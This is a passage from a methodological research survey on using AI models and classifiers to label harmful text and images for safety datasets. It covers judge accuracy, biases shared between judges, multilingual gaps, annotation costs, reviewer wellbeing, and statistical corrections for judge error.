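A model's agreement with human annotators is best judged against how well people agree with each other on the same task. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report a kappa of 0.67 between their annotators, so GPT-4o's 0.64 is close to the human level. Counting near misses as partial agreement raises its kappa to 0.67 as well. A harder task may explain why 0.64 looks poor beside Li and colleagues' 94%.

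### What the errors do to a result

An error rate that is tolerable for one use can be too high for another. Poppi and colleagues report that 39% of the generated pairs in ViSUv2 combine a safe caption with an unsafe picture or an unsafe caption with a safe picture. Some of these mixed pairs may come from labelling errors, which weakens the figure as evidence that harmful texts often produce harmless pictures and that harmless texts sometimes produce harmful ones. If the caption and picture in every pair were really both safe or both unsafe, but 14% of the caption labels and 19% of the picture labels were wrong at random, about 28% of the pairs would still appear mixed. The real share of mixed pairs could therefore be well below 39%, although errors can also hide some.

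The same problem affects comparisons between languages. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that a model's answers to the 12 translations of a prompt all got the same label only 12.8% of the time. They conclude that safety training doesn't carry over reliably from one language to another. Part of the inconsistency may come from the judge. If a judge mislabelled 10% of answers at random, 12 equally safe answers would all be labelled safe only 28% of the time. Differences between models are harder to attribute to judge error, since the same judge labelled every model's answers. It labelled 84% of Grok-3's answers safe and 5% of Qwen 1.5's.

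Rare failures are the hardest to measure because false alarms can outnumber them. If a chat model gives harmful answers to 3% of requests, and the judge has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the measured rate is 7.6%. Evaluators can correct for the judge's error rates, but they need human labels to estimate them.

### Two verdicts on OpenAI's image moderation

Image classifiers are the older way of labelling pictures automatically, and results conflict on whether they are accurate enough to replace human annotators. On the images in JailbreakDiffBench, Jin and colleagues measured a recall of 0.040 for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.864 for GPT-4o. But Leng and colleagues found that OpenAI's service agreed with people on 89.2% of images, about as often as their two annotators agreed with each other before discussion.

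The mix of images could explain the whole difference between the two figures, even without any change in the software. Recall is measured only on harmful images, while agreement also includes harmless ones. If about 11% of the images in a collection are harmful, a labeller that catches 4% of them and never flags a harmless image will agree with people on 89.2% of the collection. If half the images are harmful, the same agreement requires a recall of at least 78%.

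The categories probably matter as well. When OpenAI added images to its moderation service in 2024, it supported them only for sexual content, violence and self-harm, and kept hate, harassment and other categories text-only. Jin and colleagues' scheme covers nine harms, including copyright and political content. If their harmful images were spread evenly over the nine, and the service caught every image of sexual content and physical harm but nothing else, its recall would be 0.22. Missing categories could explain much of the low score, but the measured recall was only 0.040, so there is probably another problem too.

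The threshold is a likely cause, and it also explained most of the service's misses in the text test. In the 2026 measurement, the service had a recall of 68.6% on violent images, so it can do far better than 0.040 on a harm it covers. The two studies may also have used different versions of the service.

GPT-4o's score of 0.864 should be read with similar caution. The model flagged more than half of the harmless prompts in the text test, and a labeller that flags too much will also have high recall on pictures.

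### Classifiers outside the rules they learned

A classifier's score depends on how closely the test data resemble its training data. Q16 detected most of the violent and disturbing pictures in T2I-RiskyPrompt, but two versions of Q16 detected 29.7% and 32.0% of the pictures that Wang and colleagues made to test CLUE. Many of these pictures break rules about poses, beds or bathing, which Q16 wasn't trained to detect. LlavaGuard, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge safety, detected 26.1%. LLaVA-v1.6-34B, a general-purpose model of the same size, detected 93.6% when used with CLUE.

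Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned classifiers don't generalise beyond the rules they were trained on. Li and colleagues argue for training a specialised judge on human labels, because general models, including GPT models, miss some of the risks in their scheme. Their judge, ImageGuard, did better than the general models on their tests. Each group tested its method on its own categories, so both can be right. A specialised classifier makes sense when the policy won't change and thousands of human labels already exist, but a general model with careful instructions is easier to adapt when the rules are new or likely to change.

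An automated labeller can become less accurate when the kind of picture changes, even if the labelling rules stay the same. *UnsafeBench*, which Qu, Shen and colleagues published in 2025, contains about 10,000 photographs and generated pictures labelled for 11 kinds of harm. It reports that classifiers trained on photographs were less effective on generated pictures, which differ in quality, style and layout. A painting of a massacre, for example, may contain few of the visual cues that a classifier learned from news photographs. Anyone using a classifier to label an image model's output therefore needs to audit the classifier on generated pictures, preferably from a recent model, because newer models may produce pictures that look more like photographs.

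Different classifiers can give opposite answers on the same collection. Poppi and colleagues ran NudeNet and Q16 on 80 pictures from an older dataset, and 75.4% of them were flagged by at least one of the two. GPT-4 flagged none. This could be due to the set-up, for example if GPT-4 declined to answer and the researchers counted that as "safe". On the unsafe pictures in ViSUv2, GPT-4 agreed with the classifiers' labels 85.1% of the time.

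### Errors that several models share

Model annotators disagree with one another on 10 to 20% of the items in BeaverTails, a dataset of chat exchanges. Each item has only two possible labels, so when two models disagree, one of them must be wrong by any single standard. Two models that disagree on 20% of the items therefore have an average error rate of at least 10%, even if each gives stable and confident answers. Changing the annotator could change a benchmark score by more than the gap between the models being tested.

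Combining several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose five models each mislabel 10% of items independently, and a builder keeps the items on which at least four agree. Only about one in 2,000 of the remaining labels would be wrong. Even with error rates of 30%, only 5% to 6% would be. In BabelSafe, where five models from different companies voted this way, the majority of human annotators did not support 17.3% of the labels on responses. Either the models share many of their errors, or they apply a different standard from the annotators. In both cases, agreement between the models overstates how far people would accept the labels.

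Shared errors are especially damaging when the labeller also influences the system being tested. Poppi and colleagues used labels from NudeNet and Q16 to train ShieldCLIP, a text and image encoder that steers image models away from harmful content, then used the same two classifiers to count the harmful images the models still produced. With Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P prompts, the share of images flagged as harmful fell from 38.1% to 3.5%. If both classifiers overlook some kind of harm, the training labels mark it as safe and the test doesn't count it, so the improvement can look larger than it is. They reduce this risk by repeating the test with LlavaGuard and collecting human judgements, and they acknowledge that labelling errors may carry over into the trained encoder.

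A chat model and its judge can also come from the same developer. GPT-4o judged the answers of GPT-4o mini in IndicSafe and those of o4-mini in MME-Safety. A judge trained similarly to the chat model may accept its evasive or biased answers. Shi and colleagues mention possible biases in GPT-4o as a limitation, but measuring the effect would require people, or at least a judge from another developer, to label the same answers.

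Judges can also react to style. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 model judges for *Safer or Luckier?* and found that apologetic wording alone could shift a judge's preference between two answers by up to 98%. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri cite this work as evidence that model judges correlate strongly with human ratings, although, according to its subtitle, such judges "are not robust to artifacts". An average agreement figure can hide this problem if polite answers are usually safer. The problem becomes visible when a developer trains a model to apologise more and the judge's safety scores rise as a result.

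To guard against such cues, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite 1,000 unsafe responses as safe ones with the same length, tone and structure. A judge that relies on style should do badly on these pairs. Zhao and colleagues used the pairs to test moderation models, but a dataset builder could test a model annotator the same way before giving it the real dataset.

### Local languages

Average agreement can also hide poor performance in particular languages. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri give an average kappa of 0.63 across their 12 languages, but warn that GPT-4o may miss culturally specific harms. They also observe that harmful outputs go unnoticed more often in languages with less digital text. For a prompt about whether a particular caste is superior, GPT-4o labelled the answers unsafe in English and Hindi, but safe or ambiguous in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi. The chat models may have answered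 differently in those three languages, or GPT-4o may have understood the answers less well. Speakers of those languages have to read the answers to find out which.

It seems unlikely that the failures occur because the model can't represent the characters of some scripts. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri ran 5,000 prompts through the text-splitting software of two other multilingual models, and there were no unknown pieces of text in any of the 12 languages. This is only indirect evidence about GPT-4o, which uses different software, and a model that can represent the characters of a slur may still not recognise it as a slur.

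The audit of BabelSafe shows a much smaller effect of language. Agreement on responses ranges from 69.5% in Italian to 75.0% in Chinese, with English at 74.5% and Turkish at 73.0%. With 20 responses per language, these gaps could easily be due to chance. All of BabelSafe's languages also have plenty of written material and official documents about AI, so the result is weak evidence about Odia.

A dataset builder working in a less widely written language can't rely on a judge's average accuracy in more widely written ones. An audit that is large enough overall may still include too few answers in each language. If a judge is right on 90% of 1,200 answers, with 100 in each of 12 languages, the 95% interval for its accuracy is about 88% to 92% overall, but about 84% to 96% for a single language where it is also right on 90%.

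### Could a model replace one of the annotators?

Agreement figures have no natural pass mark. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose testing whether a model matches the rest of a group of annotators about as well as a member of the group does.

The test needs at least three people who have labelled the same items. Researchers set one person aside and, for each item, compare how many of the others gave the same label as that person and how many gave the same label as the model. Let ρ(model) be the share of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as the person does, and ρ(person) the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count for both. The model wins against this person if a statistical test supports

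ρ(model) > ρ(person) − ε

where ε is an allowance for the model being cheaper and faster. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. They repeat this for every annotator, correct for the number of tests, and pass the model if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three skilled annotators label 100 pictures, and the researchers set aside one of them, Ana. The model matches the other two better than Ana does on 10 pictures, Ana matches them better on 14, and they tie on 76. Counting ties for both, ρ(model) is 0.86 and ρ(Ana) is 0.90. The gap of 0.04 is well within the allowance of 0.15, and its standard error is about 0.05, so the model wins this comparison before the correction for repeated tests.

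A model that passes the test is an acceptable substitute for a member of this group on items like these, if one accepts the chosen allowance, but its labels may still be wrong. If all three annotators overlook an extremist symbol, a model that also overlooks it scores better than one that recognises it. The test is also easier to pass when the annotators agree less with each other. If they labelled at random, almost any model would match the group as well as they do, given enough items. Researchers should therefore report agreement between the annotators along with the result.

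Passing the test overall can hide the same weak spots as an average score. A model could do well on nudity, which makes up most of many collections, and fail on stereotypes, self-harm or answers in Odia. Running the test separately for each important category and language would reveal this, provided each has enough items and the annotators know the language and the harm in question. The test would still leave out the views of people outside the annotator group. When raters from different backgrounds disagree about pictures, a model that passes with one group may fail with another, so the builder has to decide whose judgement the model should stand in for.

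## What labelling costs and how to divide the work

A model annotator makes mistakes even when it does about as well as a person, so a dataset builder still has to decide how many labels people should check. That depends on how much a human judgement costs, how disturbing the material is, and how far a small sample of human labels can correct the automatic results.

### A formula for the cost

If *N* prompts each produce *K* outputs, and *A* annotators each spend a time *t* on every output, the cost is roughly

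cost = *w* × (*N* × *K* × *A* × *t* × (1 + *b*) + *H*) + *G*

Here *w* is hourly pay, *b* is break time as a fraction of working time, *H* is the hours spent on training and settling disputes, and *G* is the cost of generating the outputs.

A check about the size of the one behind T2I-RiskyPrompt would cost about $4,400 if two annotators judged every picture, each judgement took ten seconds, and pay were $12 an hour, including breaks. Zhang and colleagues collected 12,251 prompts, generated four pictures for each prompt that reached that stage, and scheduled a ten-minute break after every 30 minutes of work. Four pictures for all 12,251 prompts would make 49,004 pictures, which would need 98,008 judgements. These would take about 272 hours, or about 363 hours with breaks.

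This isn't what the real check cost. Zhang and colleagues removed near-duplicate prompts before generating pictures, so there were fewer to judge. They also describe their annotators as volunteers.

The table shows what some additions would cost at the same rates, with breaks included except for the training.

| Addition | Extra hours | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| A third annotator for every picture | 181 | $2,180 |
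| A third annotator only where the first two disagree, if that is 10% of pictures | 18 | $220 |
| A one-minute risk reason for each of 6,432 prompts | 143 | $1,720 |
| A one-minute risk reason for each of 20,792 harmful pictures | 462 | $5,540 |
| Four hours of training for ten annotators | 40 | $480 |

Having a third annotator judge only the disputed items costs a tenth as much as having them judge every item. Writing a separate reason for each harmful image costs more than the two-person check. Reviewers could save much of the time spent writing reasons by choosing them from a list, at least in categories such as bloody content, where three standard reasons cover nearly all the samples.

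The ten-second figure is the least certain of these assumptions. A reviewer can recognise an exposed body at a glance but may need a minute to decide whether a picture is a political metaphor, and the cost of judging rises in proportion to the time taken.

### Published prices

Mohammed, Adams and colleagues (2026) give prices for both human and model labels in *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models*. Their dataset contains videos of emotional social scenes rather than safety material, but building either kind of dataset involves finding relevant items in a large pool. They assume a person takes three minutes per video and earns $8 an hour, the minimum that the recruitment platform Prolific recommends. The models are given only each video's title and description, and the authors calculate their price at the half-price rate that providers charge for requests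 sent in batches.

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| A person's judgement of one video | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.2's judgement of one title and description | About $0.002 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6's judgement of one title and description | About $0.004 |
| One picture from NanoBananaPro, an image model | $0.10 |
| Five seconds of video from Seedance 2.0, a video model | $0.75 |

The model prices per item come from dividing the total bills, $2.52 and $3.70, by the 1,047 items in the test.

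Labelling pictures with a model would also be cheap. If each picture and its instructions took 1,500 input tokens and the answer took 100 output tokens, GPT-5.2 could label all 49,004 pictures in the illustration for about $100. Five models at similar prices would cost about $500, far less than the $4,400 for two people.

Generation can cost more than either kind of labelling. At ten cents each, generating the same pictures would cost about $4,900. Zhang and colleagues used open models, which researchers can run on their own computers, probably for less. With commercial video models, a five-second clip costs more than the three minutes of human time that Mohammed and colleagues allow for judging a video, so cutting back on human labels would save less than half of the total cost.

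### What a cheap filter loses

Mohammed and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which of 298 videos people should watch. The number of relevant videos found is calculated from their costs.

| First filter | Total cost | Relevant videos found | Cost per relevant video |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, people watch everything | $119.20 | 87 | $1.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | $47.47 | 49 | $0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $54.28 | 62 | $0.87 |
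| Qwen3.6 | $48.00 | 65 | $0.74 |
| Gemma 4 | $46.00 | 63 | $0.73 |
| Keyword rules | $27.60 | 37 | $0.75 |

Mohammed and colleagues write that Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the most expensive model per relevant video, but their table shows that GPT-5.2 is.

Every filter lowers the cost per relevant video, but even the best one misses a quarter of the relevant videos. Filters with similar costs per relevant video can also differ widely in how many they find. The keyword rules and Gemma 4 differ by only two cents per relevant video, yet Gemma 4 finds 26 more. Watching every video instead of filtering with Gemma 4 would find another 24 for an extra $73.20, or about $3 each. A builder needs to estimate how many relevant videos a filter misses before deciding whether finding them is worth the price.

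They may well be worth it for a safety dataset, because the harmful items that a text filter discards tend to have ordinary wording.

Mohammed and colleagues also tried replacing each of their four human annotators with a model. They tested four models, and every replacement significantly reduced the panel's agreement. A model can thus save money as a first filter even on a task where it would be a poor substitute for an annotator.

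### Exposure to disturbing material

Reviewing gore and sexual violence for hours can distress people, and an hourly wage doesn't measure that distress. Zhang and colleagues accepted only adults in good physical and mental health, without heart disease or a fear of blood. They showed volunteers examples beforehand and let them withdraw at any time without penalty. Their description of these precautions shows which harms they anticipated, but it doesn't include how many people withdrew or how the volunteers felt afterwards, so readers can't judge from it how well the precautions worked.

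*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators for RabakBench, the benchmark for languages used in Singapore, could opt out of sensitive tasks. The researchers say they tried to avoid exposing people unduly to harmful material.

Such precautions can also affect the labels. If the people most disturbed by violent pictures decline the work or leave early, the remaining annotators may be more tolerant of violence than the public. A builder should still let them leave, but record how many left and what they were reviewing.

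A simple way to measure exposure is to count how many times someone looks at a harmful item. T2I-RiskyPrompt contains 20,792 harmful pictures, so two reviewers per picture would make 41,584 views before anyone wrote a risk reason. At ten seconds per picture, a reviewer would see 180 pictures in half an hour. If the harmful pictures were spread evenly among the 49,004 in the illustration, about 76 of those 180 would be harmful.

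Automation can save reviewers a lot of time while only slightly reducing their exposure to harmful pictures. Suppose 44.4% of 10,000 pictures are harmful, and a model annotator has a recall of 0.864 and a false-positive rate of 0.029. If people check only the pictures it flags, they review about 4,000, which is 60% fewer. But about 3,840 of those are harmful, so the number of harmful viewings falls by only 14%. The work also becomes more unpleasant, because 96% of the pictures people review are harmful, up from 44.4%.

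Checking a random sample takes less time and exposes people to fewer harmful pictures. If people check 500 of the 10,000 pictures, they see about 222 harmful ones, 95% fewer than in a full check.

### Four ways to divide the work

The table compares ways for people to check 10,000 automatically labelled pictures. The costs assume two annotators per picture at the same rates as before. The range for conflicts assumes that two models each get 1,000 labels wrong and that their errors are either independent or mostly shared.

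| What people check | Pictures checked | Cost | What the builder gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | $890 | A human label for every picture |
| A random audit sample | 500 | $44 | An estimate of the error rate, but few corrected labels |
| Conflicts between two models | 800 to 1,800 | $71 to $160 | Corrections where the models disagree, but no estimate of the errors they share |
| The test set only | 2,000 | $180 | Human labels for measuring results, but unchecked training labels |

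Fully checking a set of this size is fairly inexpensive, so reviewers' exposure to harmful material or a shortage of qualified people may be a better reason not to do it. Cost matters more for a collection like SafeAtlas-VL, which has 1.5 million items, or for text that takes much longer to judge.

Having people check only the test set makes sense for a builder training a filter. Mistakes in the training labels may produce a worse filter, but a human-checked test set can reveal that. Mistakes in the test labels are harder to notice, because they can make a good filter look bad or hide a fault that the filter learned from the same model annotator. If the human-checked test set reveals such a fault, the builder still has to relabel some of the training data to fix it.

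Chua and colleagues used people mainly to choose the model annotators. Six people fluent in Singlish, Singapore's local form of English, each labelled the same 50 examples. The researchers used the alternative annotator test to compare six models with this panel, and picked three. Those three models then labelled all 1,341 examples in six harm categories by majority vote. The panel made 300 sets of judgements, and would have had to make 8,046 if all six people had labelled every example.

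The saving is large, but 50 examples are few for choosing models that must recognise six kinds of harm, some with two levels of severity. If only three examples concerned self-harm, the test would give very little evidence of how well a model recognises it. Chua and colleagues also translated the collection into Chinese, Malay and Tamil and kept the original labels, so any wrong label was repeated in all three translations. They put much of the remaining human effort into the translations. Language experts reviewed examples over several rounds, and other experts rated a sample of the results.

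A builder also has to choose between checking more items and using more annotators per item. Zhao and colleagues had ten people judge each of 1,040 items, for 10,400 judgements in all. Two judgements on each of 5,200 items would have taken the same work and measured average label accuracy more precisely, but ten judgements per item better show which items people disagree about.

### Why conflicts aren't enough

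Checking only the items on which models disagree misses the mistakes they share, and even strong models share some. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), two people labelled a sample of 200 chat responses. The automatic judge under study had confidently passed ten of the harmful ones. GPT-4o-mini, which serves as a second judge for uncertain cases, missed all ten. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both much stronger models, caught the same one and missed the other nine.

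GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on the responses the original judge was uncertain about, catching eight of the nine harmful ones. A stronger second judge may therefore help with doubtful cases but miss most of the errors the first judge makes with confidence.

Ten responses are a small sample, and some of their labels may be disputable. The two people disagreed on 29 of the 200 responses, and for those the researchers used the label from one designated annotator. Still, a builder who sent people only the responses that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 labelled differently would have found few, if any, of the nine that both missed.

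The remedy is to have people also check a random sample of the items on which the models agree. For AICompanionBench, Ren and colleagues used models to reduce 43,851 conversations to 2,295 for one reader. If a conversation takes 30 seconds to read, that cut the work from about 365 hours to 19. Reading another 300 conversations, chosen at random from the 35,185 that the first screening had passed, would have taken two and a half hours. If none of the 300 had been harmful, then probably less than 1% of the 35,185, or about 350 conversations, would have been harmful. If six had been harmful, the best estimate would have been about 700 harmful conversations among the 35,185.

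### Correcting a rate from an audit sample

An audit sample gives estimates of a model annotator's recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*. If the model flags a share *m* of all outputs, the corrected share of harmful ones is

*e* = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

If the model flags 40% of outputs, with a recall of 0.864 and a false-positive rate of 0.029, then

*e* = (0.40 − 0.029) / (0.864 − 0.029) ≈ 0.444

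So about 44% of the outputs are harmful. Subtracting *f* removes the flags that would appear even if every output were harmless, and dividing by *r* − *f* corrects for the harmful outputs that the model misses.

This correction was developed for imperfect medical tests in the 1970s. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges and calculate the uncertainty in the result. Apart from small-sample adjustments, the variance is

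Var(*e*) ≈ [*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + *e*² × *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *e*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*n*₀] / (*r* − *f*)²

where *n* is the number of outputs that the model labelled, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs in the audit sample.

Suppose the model labels 10,000 outputs and people audit 500 of them, finding that 222 are harmful. After the audit is used to correct the model's labels, the 95% interval for the share of harmful outputs is about 41.5% to 47.4%. With the 500 human labels alone, it would be about 40% to 49%. People would have to label about 1,080 outputs to get an interval as narrow without the model.

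The advantage disappears when harm is rare. With the same recall and false-positive rate, and a very large number of automatic labels, the correction is less precise than the audit labels alone when fewer than about 5% of outputs are harmful. That threshold rises to about 17% for a judge that is right on 90% of both harmful and harmless outputs. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbot answers, and found that none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, a different benchmark.

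A weak judge also makes the correction unstable. If recall is 0.6 and the false-positive rate is 0.4, the correction divides by their difference, 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share changes the corrected share by five points. If a judge with a false-positive rate of 2.9% flags only 2% of outputs, the corrected share is negative, and the builder has to report it as zero with an interval.

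### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, propose another way to combine many automatic labels with a few human ones. In its simplest form,

estimate = mean automatic label over all outputs + mean of (human label − automatic label) in the audit sample

with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Suppose the model flags 40% of 10,000 outputs. In a random audit sample of 500, it flags 42% and people call 46% harmful. The mean difference in the sample is 4 points, so the estimate is 40% + 4% = 44%.

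The human labels alone would give an estimate of 46%. The model flagged a larger share of the sample than of the full set, which suggests that the sample contains slightly more harm, and the combined estimate adjusts for this. If the human labellers found 31 harmful outputs that the model had missed and rejected 11 of its flags, the 95% interval is about ±2.7 points, compared with ±4.4 for human labels alone.

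Angelopoulos and colleagues assume nothing about the accuracy of the model that supplies the labels, because the audit measures its average error directly. If the model is poor, the differences between human and automatic labels vary more, which widens the interval but leaves it valid. However, the audit sample has to represent the outputs the builder wants to measure.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds the condition that the automatic labels must be independent of the human-labelled data. Builders could easily break this condition by rewriting the judge's instructions until they work well on the audit sample. The judge will then look more accurate on that sample than it is on other outputs. Builders should therefore use one human-labelled sample to improve the instructions and a fresh one to estimate the error.

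A very weak judge can make this estimate less precise than human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) reduces that risk with a weight λ:

estimate = mean human label in the sample + λ × (mean automatic label over all outputs − mean automatic label in the sample)

When λ is 1, this gives the original method, and when λ is 0, it gives the human average. In the example, the estimate is 46% + λ × (40% − 42%). The method sets λ from the data, and its developers report that the result is essentially never worse than either of the two simpler methods, so it is a sensible choice when harm is rare or nobody knows how good the judge is.

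Researchers have started to use these methods to make safety decisions as well as to report scores. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests whether a language model is safe enough to certify, using a small set with both human and judge labels and a larger set with only judge labels.

### Reusing an old audit

A builder who has already paid for an audit may want to reuse it on a new collection. If the judge's recall and false-positive rate stay at 0.864 and 0.029, but only 10% of the new outputs are harmful, compared with 44% of the old ones, the judge will flag 11.25% of the new outputs.

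| Method using the old audit | Estimate for the new collection |
|---|---|
| Correction from recall and false-positive rate | 10% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 15.6% |
| Human average from the old audit | 44% |

Prediction-powered inference adds the difference of about 4.4 points from the old collection, where missed harm outnumbered false alarms. It does so even though the judge flags slightly too much on the new collection. The correction from recall and false-positive rate still works because it doesn't assume the same share of harm in both collections. Lee and colleagues prefer it mainly for this reason.

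But this correction works only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and they may change with the model that produced the outputs. Suppose two image models both produce harmful pictures 44% of the time. The judge has a recall of 0.864 on model A's pictures but only 0.70 on model B's, where the harm is less obvious. If the builder corrects both results with the error rates from A, B appears to produce harmful pictures only about 35% of the time.

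*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one set of judge error rates for two models can reverse their comparison. Fiedler used model judges to mark two language models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, an academic benchmark. For the judge Mistral Large, the share of correct biology answers it accepted (*r*) minus the share of wrong ones it accepted (*f*) was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. In one biology comparison, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

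Fiedler recommends measuring *r* − *f* separately for each model before sharing an audit between them. This reduces the savings, since people have to label outputs from every model. But if people label only one model's outputs, they can't tell whether the judge treats the models differently.

### What correction leaves wrong

Both methods correct an average without correcting the individual labels behind it. In the example with 10,000 outputs and a corrected rate of 44.4%, the judge would have missed about 604 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged about 161 harmless ones. The corrected rate can be accurate while those roughly 765 labels stay wrong, except for the few that people find in the audit. This may not matter to a developer comparing harm rates, but a filter trained on the labels would learn those mistakes.

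Each important category also needs its own correction, with enough human labels to support it, because errors in different categories can cancel out in the total.

The corrected rate also depends on the standard the annotators used. Lee and colleagues treat human evaluation as the truth and assume that people either agree or settle disagreements by a fixed rule. Any mistakes the annotators share therefore carry over into the corrected rate.

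### Matching the work to the purpose

Correction is enough for some uses but not others, so a builder should decide what the dataset is for before paying for human labels. The purpose also determines how detailed the labels should be and whether prompts need to produce harm reliably.

| Purpose | What people should check | Granularity | Prompt effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing image models' harm rates | A random sample of each model's pictures | Main categories | Moderate, so that the models' scores can differ |
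| Showing that harmful outputs are rare in a service | A large random sample of outputs | Harmful or harmless, with severity if some failures matter more | The same as for the service's real prompts |
| Testing a filter | Every item in the test set | Categories, with harmless near misses | Important only if the filter is meant to predict or judge the output |
| Training a filter | A random sample, conflicts between models, and the whole test set | Several separate labels, which the builder can combine later | Mixed, with harmless outputs included |
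| Finding out why a model fails | Every failure under investigation | Subcategories and risk reasons | High for the harm in question |
| Studying what users ask for | A random sample of users' prompts | Categories of aim | Any, because filtering by output would distort the sample |
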